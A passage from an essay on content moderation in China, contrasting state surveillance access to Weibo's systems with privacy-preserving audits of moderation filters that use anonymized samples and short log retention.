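CPJ's *Challenged in China* reports that companies running microblogs in China must give public security agencies access to their internal systems, where officers can themselves enter keywords to block and delete photographs and videos. An internal notice from Weibo's parent company ordered staff to delete "harmful" posts within five minutes and to check posts by blacklisted users before publication. A Chinese law requiring companies to keep better moderation records would improve this access, whatever its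 stated purpose. Klonick cites the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who argues that automated moderation elsewhere also creates new information for surveillance.

An audit needs much less data than surveillance does, however. The auditor in the example above read 20,000 of almost 99 million posts and did not need to know who wrote them, while a censor looking for particular people needs every post, with names. A law could therefore let auditors take samples without names and require companies to delete the full logs after a short time. This would make some audits harder, because checking whether a filter treats a minority fairly requires some information about the people who wrote the posts, but the auditor needs only their language or region, not their identity. An agency that requests complete records with names, saying it needs them to audit a filter, is asking for more than the audit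 requires.
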